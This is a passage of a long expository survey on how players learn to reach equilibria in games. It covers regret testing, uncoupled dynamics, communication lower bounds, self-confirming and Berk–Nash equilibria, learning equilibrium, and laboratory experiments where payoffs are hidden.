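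In 2003, Foster and Young proposed a method called hypothesis testing that brings the players' actual probabilities close to equilibrium. Following the steps Young sets out, Rowena picks a random hypothesis about the probability that Colin shows heads, and plays nearly a best response to it. From time to time she tests it by counting how often he shows heads over the next several hundred rounds. If the share of heads is too far from her hypothesis, she picks a new one at random. Otherwise she keeps it.

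When play is away from equilibrium, at least one player's hypothesis is wrong and soon fails a test. Hypotheses seldom fail near equilibrium, where they are all about right, so the players spend nearly all their time there. If they slowly make their tests longer and stricter, their behaviour converges in probability to the set of Nash equilibria in any finite game. Foster and Young's earlier theorem on prediction doesn't rule this out, because these players only approximately optimize.

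In Foster and Young's regret testing (2006), players choose strategies without forming hypotheses about each other. Rowena picks a mixed strategy at random and uses it for a long block of rounds. If some fixed action would have earned noticeably more, she picks another strategy at random. Otherwise, she keeps the one she has.

Suppose both players of matching pennies do this, and tolerate an average regret of 0.1. Rowena picks an 80% chance of heads and Colin picks 50%. She earns zero on average whatever she shows, so she keeps her strategy. Colin could have earned 0.6 by always showing tails, so he tries another strategy, which will probably lead her to change hers too. They both stop only when each shows heads between about 45% and 55% of the time, and only about one random pair of strategies in a hundred meets this condition.

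Regret testing also has a completely uncoupled version. Foster and Young proved that their method works for two players. Fabrizio Germano and Gábor Lugosi extended it to almost all games with more players, partly by having even contented players occasionally pick a new strategy.

Babichenko (2012), in *Completely uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibria*, proved that there is no finite-memory rule that leads completely uncoupled players to a pure equilibrium (one where nobody randomizes) in almost all games that have one. Such players can still reach approximate equilibria, where nobody could gain more than a small amount by deviating.

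### How long the search takes

Random search is slow when there are many players. Suppose ten players have two actions each, and only one of the 1,024 combinations is an equilibrium. Players using the two-round rule must play it twice in a row by chance, which takes about a million rounds.

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm observed in 2004 that the amount of information players must exchange to find an equilibrium limits how fast any uncoupled rule can be. Each player's payoffs are private at the start, and the others can learn about them only from what that player does. Choosing one of N actions conveys at most log₂ N bits. So if players must exchange a great many bits to find an equilibrium, no uncoupled rule can find one in a few rounds.

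Hart and Mansour (2010), in *How long to equilibrium?*, proved that the number of bits players must exchange to reach an equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of players, whether or not the equilibrium involves randomizing. If each player marks the outcomes in which their own action is a best response, an equilibrium without randomizing is an outcome that everybody has marked. With 30 players and two actions each, there are over a billion outcomes to compare. But the size of the payoff tables doesn't fully explain the exponential growth, because players with equally large tables can reach a correlated equilibrium with a number of bits that grows only polynomially.

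Even in two-player games, finding an approximate equilibrium can require a lot of communication. Yakov Babichenko and Aviad Rubinstein (2016), in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*, showed that if each player has N actions, the number of bits they must exchange grows at least as fast as some fixed power of N. Göös and Rubinstein (2018), in *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, raised that power to almost 2. Each player's payoff table has N² cells, so in the worst case the players can do little better than describe their whole tables to each other.

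Players can reach coarse correlated equilibrium far more quickly. With N actions, a standard rule given by Hartline has expected regret of at most 2√(ln N / n) after n rounds, if payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and players can see what every action would have earned. With 1,000 actions, expected regret falls below 0.1 in fewer than 3,000 rounds.

These are worst cases, and many games are much easier. But they rule out the general argument that people must reach a Nash equilibrium if they play for long enough, because in some games that would take longer than anyone's lifetime.

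### Rules that follow trends

The smooth rules in Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem depend only on current strategies. A higher-order rule also uses other information, such as whether an action's payoff has been rising or falling. Jeff Shamma and Gürdal Arslan showed in 2005 that smooth, uncoupled rules of this kind can reach the equilibrium of Jordan's game.

In the earlier example, each player responded to the next player's current excess of heads, and the swings doubled every 1.4 units of time. Suppose each player responds instead to what that excess would be one unit of time later if the current trend continued. Then the swings halve every 1.4 units. The players still don't respond directly to their own strategies, but each has an extra variable that tracks the trend. These variables add negative terms to the diagonal of the Jacobian, so the diagonal no longer has to sum to zero.

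Toonsi and Shamma (2025), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, study finite games with an isolated equilibrium in which every player gives every action a positive probability. They show that for any such game, under a mild technical condition, some higher-order uncoupled rule leads to that equilibrium from nearby starting points and still works if the payoffs change slightly.

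But no single smooth rule works for every game. Toonsi and Shamma construct two four-player games, and each player keeps the same payoff table in both. In one game, each player's payoff depends on the next player around a circle. In the other, the players form two separate pairs. Both games have the same equilibrium probabilities, and the players can't tell from their own payoffs which game they are in. Toonsi and Shamma prove that any smooth rule that is stable at the equilibrium of one game is unstable at the equilibrium of the other. Stability in both would require the two Jacobians to have determinants of the same sign, but the signs are opposite.

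Some equilibria also require very strange rules. In a game where two players each earn 1 if they match and nothing otherwise, both players tossing coins is a mixed equilibrium. Toonsi and Shamma give a pair of rules that leads there. But if the first player uses the same rule alone to choose between an action that always earns 1 and another that always earns 0, that player ends up choosing the one that earns 0. Their earlier paper, *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023), calls such rules "unsuitable, if not irrational, as a model of learning". Failing to reach the mixed equilibrium seems a small loss in such games, because the players would do better to match every time. In zero-sum games, where tossing coins makes more sense, well-behaved rules are enough to reach equilibrium.

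Toonsi and Shamma also give a completely uncoupled version, in which players see only the payoffs they receive. It reaches the equilibrium with positive probability but not with certainty.

### What it costs to see only one's own payoff

In two-player zero-sum games, completely uncoupled players can reliably find an equilibrium by averaging their actions over time. If neither has any regret, Rowena has earned at least as much as any fixed action would have earned against Colin's average mix, and likewise for Colin. Because their payoffs sum to zero, the two average mixes form a Nash equilibrium. With standard rules, these mixes are within about 1/√t of equilibrium after t rounds.

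We can't infer from that what the players do in any particular round. In *The Harder Path*, Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) proved that getting actual play close to equilibrium takes longer. In their example, Colin's equilibrium strategy is to choose between two actions with equal probability. Rowena's depends on a small number ε in the payoffs, and she doesn't know ε. If Colin plays his equilibrium strategy exactly, both of her actions earn the same whatever ε is, so she can't learn about it. If his probability is off by δ, each round gives her a signal of size about δε.

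Rowena needs about 1/(δε)² rounds to detect a clue this small. If both players must be within g of equilibrium, δ and ε are both about g, so they need about 1/g⁴ rounds. About 1/g² rounds would be enough if Colin could stay far from equilibrium while she learned, because the clue gets weaker as his play gets closer to equilibrium.

The players need fewer rounds if they have to be close to equilibrium only on average. They can then deliberately play badly in a fraction g of the rounds and learn from those, which takes about 1/g³ rounds in all. Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds for average strategies, a million for actual play that is close on average, and 100 million for actual play that is close with high probability.

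Algorithms have only recently reached these limits. In 2023, the best known algorithm needed about 1/g⁸ rounds for actual play to be close to equilibrium with high probability. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) reduced this to about 1/g⁵ by having each player use the running average of the strategies that an ordinary rule would have chosen. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (2026) reaches the limit of 1/g⁴, and its players don't need to know in advance how long the game will last.

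The penalty disappears when players can see their opponent's actions. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that, with high probability, brings actual play within g of equilibrium in about 1/g² rounds. Each player knows which combination of actions produced each payoff, so they can estimate the payoff table one cell at a time. They can't abandon combinations that look bad, because they may need those to find out how well someone could do by deviating from a good one. They therefore keep using every action, but choose the worse ones less and less often. They revise their strategies only when the number of rounds has doubled, or about 20 times in the first million rounds.

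## What if players must also learn their own payoffs?

For most of the rules in the previous section, a player needs to know her own payoffs but not the other players'. Suppose Rowena doesn't know her own payoffs either. She has always cut coarse thread because she believes fine bolts would sell badly. If she is wrong, she won't find out by continuing to sell coarse bolts.

Rowena can see what Colin does whichever thread she cuts, but she learns the payoff only of the thread she cut, which she chose based on what she already believed. Under completely uncoupled rules, players avoid this problem by repeatedly trying every action, including the bad ones.

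The problem arises even without an opponent. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, consider a seller who quotes a price to each customer in turn and sees only whether the customer buys. The seller knows that one of two demand curves is correct, but not which. A seller who always charges the price that currently looks best may end up at a price where both curves predict the same sales, and then learns nothing more.

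### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, give a precise definition of self-confirming equilibrium, in which players may be wrong only about what would happen if somebody deviated. If player i uses strategy sᵢ and has beliefs μᵢ about the others' strategies, then

uᵢ(sᵢ, μᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(a, μᵢ) for every other strategy a,

and μᵢ gives probability 1 to strategies that match what the others really do at every point that play reaches.

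In an example that goes back to Fudenberg and David Kreps, Rowena and Colin run a firm together and earn 1 each. Either can go to court, where Mattie, the judge, will award 3 to one of them and nothing to the other, without knowing who brought the case. Rowena thinks Mattie would favour Colin, and Colin thinks Mattie would favour Rowena, so neither sues and neither learns how Mattie would rule. They can't both be right. If they agreed about Mattie's odds, at least one of them would expect 1.5 or more from suing, which is better than the 1 they earn now. The firm can survive in a self-confirming equilibrium but not in any Nash equilibrium.

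Knowing other people's payoffs can rule out some of these mistakes. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) studies a stricter version in which players use this knowledge to predict how opponents would respond to a deviation. If Rowena and Colin both know that Mattie would rather find for Rowena, Rowena sues.

If players choose simultaneously, see each other's actions and treat each round as a separate game, there are no unseen responses for them to be wrong about. If they also know their own payoffs, every self-confirming equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. If they don't, they can remain in a self-confirming equilibrium that isn't a Nash equilibrium.

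### Two firms that never learn their demand

Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar (2022), in *Convergence and Stability of Coupled Belief–Strategy Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games*, give an example of two firms with no costs. The price is either 2 − Q or 4 − 3Q, where Q is total output, plus a random error that averages zero. If the firms think the two formulas are equally likely, they expect a price of 3 − 2Q. With outputs q₁ and q₂, firm 1 expects to earn q₁(3 − 2q₁ − 2q₂), which is highest at q₁ = 3/4 − q₂/2. Firm 2 faces the same problem, so in equilibrium each produces 1/2.

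Total output is then 1, and both formulas give an average price of 1, so the firms have no reason to favour either formula, however many prices they see.

| True price | What the firms know | Output of each | Average price | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 − Q | Stuck at even odds | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 − Q | The true formula | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/9, or 0.44 |
| 4 − 3Q | Stuck at even odds | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
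| 4 − 3Q | The true formula | 4/9 | 4/3 | 16/27, or 0.59 |

If the true price is 2 − Q, both firms earn more than they would if both knew it. Together they produce 1 unit, as a monopolist would, so they earn as much as a cartel without colluding. But a firm that secretly learned the true price function would raise its output to 3/4 and earn 0.56 while its rival still produced 1/2. If the true price is 4 − 3Q, both firms produce too much and earn less than they would if both knew it.

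### What converges

In Wu and colleagues' model, players rely on a public platform, such as a navigation app or an online marketplace. The platform collects everyone's actions and payoffs, uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each possible payoff formula, and announces the updated probabilities. The players then adjust their strategies, for example by moving towards a best response. Because they all share the platform's belief, they don't have to guess what the others think about demand.

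Wu and colleagues prove that beliefs and strategies both converge with probability one if the adjustment rule would lead to an equilibrium under any fixed belief and some technical conditions hold. The limiting strategies are an equilibrium for the limiting belief. Every formula that still has positive probability under that belief gives the same payoffs as the true one for the strategies the players are using, but it may give quite different payoffs for other strategies.

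The proof starts with the odds of a false formula against the true one. Each new observation y multiplies those odds by f(y)/f\*(y), where f is the probability density under the false formula and f\* is the density under the true one. The average of this ratio is

∫ [f(y)/f\*(y)] · f\*(y) dy = ∫ f(y) dy = 1.

The odds therefore stay the same on average, whatever the players do. Since the odds also can't be negative, a standard theorem of probability implies that they converge. The players are then adjusting to nearly fixed beliefs, so their strategies converge too. Payoffs then come from almost the same distribution every round, and enough of them will rule out any formula that implies a different distribution.

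This can happen quickly. Suppose the true price is 2 − Q, the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the firms are close to the true equilibrium. The true formula predicts a price of 2/3 and the false one predicts 0, so the odds of the false formula typically fall by a factor of about 260 each month.

*Multi-agent Bayesian Learning with Best Response Dynamics* (2021) applies the theorem to firms that respond to each other's last output. For any fixed belief, a change in one firm's output changes the other's best response by half as much in the opposite direction, so outputs soon settle. The outputs have the same two possible limits, the true equilibrium and an output of 1/2 for each firm.

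In *Multi-agent Bayesian Learning with Adaptive Strategies*, Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar (2020) compare such limits with Fudenberg and Levine's self-confirming equilibria. In both, players are wrong only about things they never observe, but these firms are wrong about demand rather than about their opponents.

### When the limit is the true equilibrium

Players are sure to learn the true payoff formula if, for every belief other than certainty in that formula, equilibrium play produces payoffs that count against some formula they still consider possible. Wu and colleagues show that this condition is both necessary and sufficient.

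Their investment game satisfies this condition. Two players each choose how much to invest, and each unit invested returns s plus the total investment, where s is 0, 1 or 2. A higher s raises the return per unit by the same amount whatever the players invest, so they can always learn s from the returns. If s is 1, each player ends up investing 1/3.

Players can also reach the true equilibrium without fully learning their payoffs. In another of Wu and colleagues' examples, two opponents each choose a number, and an extra payment applies only if the numbers are more than s apart. In equilibrium the numbers are 2 apart. The players never find out whether s is 3 or 5, but neither would gain by moving far enough to find out.

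More generally, the limit is a true equilibrium if the remaining formulas agree with the truth for all strategies *near* the ones in use, and if each player's payoff is a concave function of that player's own strategy. Concavity rules out a second, higher peak elsewhere, so a player who can't gain from a small change can't gain from a large one either. The two stuck firms have concave payoffs, but they fail the first condition because their formulas agree with the truth only when total output is exactly 1.

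### Can the firms end up stuck?

Wu and colleagues prove that the true equilibrium is locally stable, meaning that if firms start close enough to it and sure enough of the true formula, they will very probably stay close. The outcome where each firm produces 1/2 fails one of their conditions for stability, because the slightest change in total output makes the two formulas predict different prices. But these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and Wu and colleagues don't rule out that the firms end up producing 1/2 each.

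In fact they can. Suppose the true price is 2 − Q, the firms always play the equilibrium for their current belief, and prices are so noisy that no single month's price changes the belief much. As the odds of the false formula approach even, total output approaches 1 and prices become less informative. The belief therefore moves more and more slowly and never gets past even odds.

If the odds start at 1/3, they must end at either 0 or 1. Their average stays at 1/3, so the chance that they end at 1, with the firms stuck, is 1/3. Firms that start out favouring the false formula are certain to get stuck, because their odds start above 1, can't fall below it, and can settle only at 0 or 1.

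More accurate prices help beliefs move away from the wrong outcome, because a single month can then move the belief well past even odds. Let L be the logarithm of the odds and σ the standard deviation of the price. When L is close to 0, each month multiplies it by about 1 + Z/(6σ), where Z is a standard normal variable. L shrinks towards zero in the long run if the average of ln |1 + Z/(6σ)| is negative, which happens when σ is above about 0.11. The wrong outcome therefore attracts nearby beliefs when σ is above this threshold and repels them when it is below.

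### How much exploration is enough?

When payoffs are concave, players can find the true equilibrium by making small random changes to their strategies, because these changes reveal any payoff formula that is wrong for nearby strategies. When each player has a finite number of actions, they only need to try every action with a small probability. But when payoffs have several peaks, players may have to try strategies far from the ones they use.

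Suppose one of the stuck firms randomly varies its output by δ above or below 1/2, while the other keeps making 1/2. At even odds between the two formulas, this costs the first firm 2δ² per month on average. The formulas predict prices that differ by 2δ, and the firm needs about 2.3σ²/δ² months to reach odds of 100 to 1 in favor of the correct one. If σ is 0.2, that is about nine months with changes of 0.1 and about 920 months with changes of 0.01. The total cost is about 0.18 in both cases, or a little over a third of a month's profit, because smaller changes cost less per month but take proportionately more months.

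If both firms then learn the result, each can expect to earn about 0.02 more per month, averaged over the two formulas, enough to recover the cost of the experiment in about ten months. But the rival would gain just as much without paying anything, so each firm may wait for the other to experiment. Wu and colleagues leave open when self-interested players would explore.

Harrison and colleagues find a solution for a seller with no rivals. The seller usually charges the price that looks best, but keeps a minimum distance from the uninformative price. Under one further assumption, this seller loses only a limited amount in total compared with one who knew the demand curve from the start.

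### When every model is wrong

So far the true formula has been one of those the players consider. In *Berk–Nash Equilibrium* (2016), Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo drop this assumption. They build on a result that the statistician Robert Berk proved in 1966: with enough data, a Bayesian whose models are all wrong comes to believe the one that is closest to the truth. The distance of a model θ from the truth is

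K(θ) = E[ln (f\*(y)/f_θ(y))],

where f\* is the true density of what the player observes, f_θ is the density that θ predicts, and the average is over true observations. If the errors are normal with a known variance, the closest model is the one whose predictions have the smallest average squared error.

In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to their own beliefs, and those beliefs give positive probability only to models with the smallest K(θ), given everyone's strategies. The closest model may therefore depend on those strategies.

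Suppose the true price is 2 − Q, where Q is the two firms' total output, but both firms are sure that it is either 1.8 − Q or 4 − 3Q. If they believe 1.8 − Q, each produces 0.6 and expects a price of 0.6. The actual price averages 0.8. But 4 − 3Q would have predicted 0.4, which is even further off, so the firms become more and more confident in 1.8 − Q. Unlike in a self-confirming equilibrium, they hold a belief that the prices they observe contradict.

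If one of the models is true, a Berk–Nash equilibrium is a kind of self-confirming equilibrium. If the players' observations also determine every payoff that matters to their choice, it is a Nash equilibrium. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the behavior of Bayesian players with slightly random payoffs converges, it converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

They may never settle down, as Nyarko showed in 1991 for a single seller. The same thing can happen to the two firms if they consider only 5.6 − 3Q and 1.4 − Q/2:

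| Formula the firms believe | Total output | Price they expect | Price the other formula predicts | True average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 − 3Q | 1.24 | 1.87 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 1.4 − Q/2 | 1.87 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.13 |

Whichever formula the players believe, their output leads to prices that favour the other one. A Berk–Nash equilibrium still exists, in which total output is 1.68 and the players assign probability 1/15 to the formula 5.6 − 3Q, but prices keep moving their belief away from it.

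A firm that saw prices 0.2 above its forecast for years would probably look for another explanation. Bayes' rule can't lead it to a model it initially gave probability zero, because that probability stays zero. Foster and Young's hypothesis testers would notice the error and reject their model, but they would still need a way to find a better one.

### Learning rules that are in equilibrium

Some researchers do without a prior. In *Efficient learning equilibrium*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004) treat the choice of a learning rule as a move in a game. Two rules are in *learning equilibrium* if neither player could earn a higher long-run average payoff by switching to another rule, whatever the payoff table is. This answers Schipper's objection that a player who knows an opponent is using an uncoupled rule may do better by teaching than by learning.

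Brafman and Tennenholtz also want learning to be fast. In an *efficient* learning equilibrium, players soon earn about as much as in some Nash equilibrium of the actual game, and any gain from deviating soon disappears. "Soon" means within a number of rounds that grows no faster than some power of the number of actions.

Such rules exist for every two-player game if both players see all actions and all payoffs. With k actions each, the players first go through all k² combinations, which takes four months in the bolts and nuts example. Once they know the payoff table, they work out an equilibrium and keep playing it. If there are several equilibria, they must have agreed in advance on a rule for choosing one.

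If Colin departs from the plan before the table is complete, Rowena has to punish him without knowing all his payoffs. She assumes that he earns the lowest possible payoff in every combination they haven't tried, and chooses the mix of actions that would hurt him most if this were true. Whenever they play a new combination in a given month, she learns what he earns in it. This can happen at most k² times, so she soon knows enough to keep his payoff down.

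### When the other player's payoffs stay hidden

Efficient learning equilibrium may be impossible if players see each other's actions but not each other's payoffs. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove this with two games that look the same to Rowena, whose payoff comes first:

| | Game 1, left | Game 1, right | Game 2, left | Game 2, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6, 0 | 0, 100 | 6, 9 | 0, 1 |
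| **Bottom** | 5, −100 | 1, 500 | 5, 11 | 1, 10 |

In game 1, Colin does better on the right whatever Rowena does, so the only equilibrium is bottom right. In game 2, he does better on the left, and the only equilibrium is top left. Efficient rules would have to lead to these outcomes nearly all the time. But in game 2, Colin can play as he would in game 1. Rowena can't tell which game they are in, so she switches to bottom. He then earns 10 instead of 9, and she earns 1 instead of 6.

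The difficulty disappears if each player can infer the other's payoffs from their own. When both always earn the same, they can choose at random for a while, seeing only their own payoffs, and then repeat the action that first earned them the highest payoff. In the bolts and nuts example, after 17 months of random choices, there is a better than 99% chance that both have cut coarse in the same month at least once. Neither has a reason to deviate, because both already earn the most they can.

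In 2005, Brafman and Tennenholtz extended the positive result to symmetric two-player games. In such a game, Colin and Rowena get the same payoff from cutting fine when the other cuts coarse, so she can learn his payoffs by trying his position herself. In 2009, Tennenholtz and Aviv Zohar found learning equilibria for symmetric congestion games, where the payoff from using a road or other resource depends on how many players use it. They also found asymmetric congestion games that have no learning equilibrium, not even an inefficient one.

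*Robust Learning Equilibrium* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2006) shows that a learning equilibrium exists in a repeated auction. In every round a seller offers the same kind of object, and the highest bidder wins and pays their bid. Each bidder knows what the object is worth to them but not what it is worth to the others. After each round, bidders see only the winning bid and how many bidders made it.

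Under their rule, each bidder starts at 1. In later rounds, they look back over a certain number of rounds, find anyone else's highest winning bid, and bid 1 more, but always at least 1 less than the object is worth to them. A bidder who has been the only top bidder in all those rounds instead lowers their bid by 1. If the object is worth 7 to Rowena and 5 to Colin, their bids rise together to 4. Colin stops there, and Rowena wins every later round with a bid of 5.

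If Rowena remembers only the last round, Colin can repeat the bids 1, 1, 3. His low bids lead her to lower hers, and he wins every third round at a price of 3. He earns 2/3 per round on average, whereas following the rule would earn him nothing in the long run. Any fixed limit on memory allows a similar trick, so the number of rounds that bidders remember must keep growing.

But bidders mustn't remember everything. Suppose the object is worth 7 to Rowena and 3 to Colin, and he bids 5 by mistake in the first round. If she never forgets this, she bids 6 forever and earns 1 per round, although a bid of 3 would win and earn her 4. Ashlagi and colleagues call a learning equilibrium robust if it remains a learning equilibrium after any finite period of mistakes. Their rule is robust if, for example, bidders look back over only the most recent half of the rounds. It also recovers if the auctioneer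 announces false results for a while.

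## What do people do in experiments when payoffs are hidden?

In a laboratory, the experimenter chooses the payoff table, pays participants according to it, and decides how much of it to show them. The experimenter can therefore give the same game to groups with different information and compare what they do.

Economists mostly explain people's choices in these experiments with two families of learning models. In belief-based models, such as fictitious play, players use others' past actions to predict what they will do next, then choose the action they expect to earn the most. This requires them to see others' actions and know how their own payoffs depend on everyone's actions. In reinforcement models, players become more likely to repeat an action if it has paid them well, so they only need to see their own earnings.

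### Hiding only the opponent's payoffs

Alshaikhmubarak, Hales and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing me, knowing you*, compared people who saw both players' payoffs with people who saw only their own. The 196 participants played in blocks of 40 rounds, with a randomly chosen opponent each time, and saw the opponent's action after every round. Some played a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both cooperated. Others played a stag hunt, with these payoffs in dollars:

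| Own choice | Opponent chooses X | Opponent chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| X | 11 | 1 |
| Y | 9 | 5 |

Both players do best if both choose X, but a player should choose X only if they think the opponent will do so with probability above 2/3. Unlike a player who sees both sets of payoffs, a player who sees only their own has to guess whether the opponent also prefers that outcome.

In the prisoner's dilemma, people who saw both sets of payoffs cooperated more at first, but play moved towards mutual defection whether or not people saw both. In the stag hunt, seeing both sets of payoffs helped people reach the better equilibrium and made a substantial difference in every round. This fits the theory, since in the prisoner's dilemma, as in the mineral springs duopoly, the opponent's payoffs don't affect the best choice.

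To see how the information had its effect, Alshaikhmubarak and colleagues fitted a version of fictitious play. Each action j has an "attraction" Aⱼ, which is the player's estimate of what it earns. After round t,

Aⱼ(t) = [φ · N(t − 1) · Aⱼ(t − 1) + πⱼ(t)] / N(t), where N(t) = φ · N(t − 1) + 1 and N(0) = 1.

Here πⱼ(t) is what the player would have earned from action j against the opponent's actual choice, and φ is the share of the weight on past experience that carries over from one round to the next. The player usually, but not always, chooses the action with the higher attraction.

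Suppose a player initially believes there is a 70% chance that the opponent will choose X. The attractions are 8 for X and 7.8 for Y. If φ is 0.8 and the first opponent chooses Y, the attractions fall to 4.1 for X and 6.2 for Y. The player will probably choose Y next, which will discourage somebody else from choosing X. Small differences in early optimism can therefore have lasting effects.

The opponent's payoffs don't appear in the formula, so knowing them can affect play only by changing the starting attractions or the way people learn. The estimates suggest that knowing them changed both. But such estimates can be badly biased if people in the same condition learn in different ways, and the experimenters had no way to test for this.

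Play also depends on whether people keep the same opponent. Alshaikhmubarak and colleagues' supplement describes an experiment by Feltovich and Oda (2014) in which people played six games, including a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma, without seeing their opponents' payoffs. Fixed pairs often coordinated better, earned more and settled down faster than people who kept changing opponents.

### Reaching equilibrium without understanding the game

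In Oechssler and Schipper's *Can You Guess the Game You're Playing?* (2000), participants played games with two actions each against the same opponent many times, then guessed the opponent's payoffs and earned money for correct answers. According to Alshaikhmubarak and colleagues' supplement, play moved towards Nash equilibrium although participants couldn't fully work out what game they were in.

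That is roughly what Nash described in his mass-action interpretation, in which players needn't know the structure of the game. But the design may have helped, because Oechssler and Schipper paid more for later rounds and rewarded correct guesses, which gave participants unusually good reasons to experiment early.

Cox, Shachat and Walker, in *An Experiment to Evaluate Bayesian Learning of Nash Equilibrium Play*, tested Jordan's theory, in which players know their own payoffs and update a shared prior about everyone else's. Participants knew which payoffs their opponent might have. The experimenters chose an example in which the theory makes a single prediction in nearly every round. When the actual game had only one equilibrium in which neither player randomizes, play converged to it, even if participants hadn't fully learned each other's payoffs. The theory did less well when the game had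 two such equilibria.

Together with the stag hunt results, this suggests that hiding the opponent's payoffs matters most when players have to settle on one of several equilibria. *Information transparency and equilibrium selection in coordination games* reports an experiment that is consistent with this. Liu and Riyanto used central rewards or punishments to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. When they told participants how the final payoffs came about, more of them chose the action that leads to the better equilibrium.

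### Seeing what rivals do and earn

People who don't know their payoff function can't calculate a best response, but they may be able to copy someone who is doing well. Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013) studied this in *From Imitation to Collusion* with 72 students in California, who played as firms in groups of two or three for 1,200 rounds of four seconds each. They moved to a new group after every 400 rounds. The students knew that all firms had the same payoff function and that it never changed, but not what it was. After each round, they saw every firm's output and profit.

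The price was 120 divided by total output, each unit cost 10 to make, and every firm also received 10 per round. The table compares the median results with three benchmarks.

| | Output, two firms | Profit, two firms | Output, three firms | Profit, three firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect competition | 6 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Nash equilibrium | 3 | 40 | 2.67 | 23.3 |
| Full collusion | 0.1 | 69 | 0.1 | 49 |
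| Observed, rounds 1–50 | 4.54 | 23.7 | 3.46 | 16.5 |
| Observed, rounds 1–400 | 3.17 | 35.5 | 3.11 | 18.7 |
| Observed, rounds 401–800 | 0.57 | 63.1 | 2.74 | 21.2 |
| Observed, rounds 801–1,200 | 0.28 | 68.5 | 2.08 | 26.7 |

At first the firms competed fiercely. All firms receive the same price, so as long as it is above cost, the firm that sells the most earns the most. Firms that copy the most profitable one therefore produce more, and the price falls towards cost. Earlier experiments had found the same thing but stopped after about 50 rounds, which is roughly when people began to change their behaviour.

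Output then fell below the Nash equilibrium. The fitted rules help explain why. In the first 50 rounds, a firm with one rival closed about 60% of the gap between their outputs if the rival was producing more, but hardly cut its output if the rival was producing less. In the last 50 rounds, it closed about a third of the gap in either case. Throughout, firms also tended to continue a change that had raised their profit and reverse one that had lowered it.

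Suppose two firms both produce x. Their combined revenue is always 120, so each earns 60 from sales, pays 10x in costs and receives its extra 10, for a profit of 70 − 10x. If they cut output together, each firm's profit rises steadily, past the equilibrium output of 3 and down to the minimum of 0.1.

At the minimum output, one firm could produce about 1 unit and raise its profit for a round from 69 to 109, while its rival's profit fell to 20. But if the rival matches the increase, the gain soon disappears. Participants clearly knew they could gain this way, because collusion collapsed in the last few rounds.

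The subjects never learned much about their payoffs. Friedman and colleagues paid them for correct answers about which changes in output would be profitable. Most knew that a firm could gain by breaking away from full collusion, but few realized that at the Nash equilibrium neither firm could gain by producing more. Their choices did not tend towards best responses, early or late. A model in which firms learn to forecast their rivals and respond optimally would have predicted the Nash equilibrium, but these firms never settled there.

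Alshaikhmubarak and colleagues' supplement describes a 2017 experiment in which Huck and colleagues showed some participants what they could have earned against their partner's last choice. These participants cooperated more than the others in the first 30 rounds, but less from about round 150 through the final round, 600. Huck and colleagues argue that the payoff information made people less likely to adopt the simple rules that lead to cooperation.

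The supplement also reports a review by Fiala and Suetens (2017) of experiments on collusion and on contributions to a shared fund. Showing people what others in their group earn reduces both collusion and contributions, while showing them what others choose generally increases both.

### Seeing only one's own earnings

Mookherjee and Sopher (1994), in *Learning-Behavior in an Experimental Matching Pennies Game*, gave one group of ten pairs full information about the opponent's past choices and payoffs, and gave another group of ten pairs none. In the uninformed group, people's choices depended on how well heads and tails had each paid off for them before, as a reinforcement model predicts. The informed players came much closer to choosing randomly and independently each round. Overall, though, both groups played heads and tails about as often as the equilibrium predicts.

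As in the earlier example of fictitious play, the totals don't show a pattern that an opponent could exploit. But an opponent who can't see the player's choices can't exploit the pattern, which may be one reason it persisted in the uninformed group.

*An Experiment on the Value of Structural Information in a 2x2 Repeated Game* (Mitropoulos, 2001) used a game called mutual fate control. One of Rowena's two buttons gives Colin a point and the other gives him nothing. Colin's buttons do the same for her. Neither player's choice affects their own payoff, so every combination of choices is a Nash equilibrium and neither player ever has any regret.

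Players can still reach the best outcome if each repeats a choice after earning a point and switches after earning nothing. If neither gives in the first round, both earn nothing, so both switch to giving and continue to give. If only Colin gives, Rowena earns a point and repeats her choice, while Colin earns nothing and switches. Now neither gives, so both give in the next round. Both players are therefore giving by round 3.

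Mitropoulos had fixed pairs play for 100 rounds and showed each player only their own points. In one condition, 17 pairs knew only that each player would earn 0 or 1 point per round, depending on both players' choices. Only 7 of these pairs coordinated. In the other condition, 14 pairs also knew that each player had one button that gave the other player a point and one that didn't, but not which was which. Of these pairs, 13 coordinated, and average earnings were 24.76 German marks out of a possible 30, compared with 18.25 in the first condition.

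Players in both conditions saw exactly the same kind of feedback, so a learning model that uses only feedback can't explain the difference. A questionnaire gives some idea of what changed. In the less informed condition, 16 of 32 people said they had chosen at random at some point, and 7 said they had repeated winning choices. In the other, 7 of 25 mentioned choosing at random and 16 mentioned repeating winning choices. One sentence about the structure of the game apparently led people to use a different rule. (People's accounts of their own strategies are weak evidence, but the difference in coordination is hard to attribute to chance.)

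### Inside a black box

Nax, Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2016), in *Learning in a black box*, hid even the fact that participants were playing a game. The 236 participants made 80 decisions each. In every round, they received 40 coins and could put any number into a shared fund. The computer multiplied the contributions by 1.6 or 6.4 and divided the total equally among a group of four strangers, regrouped each round.

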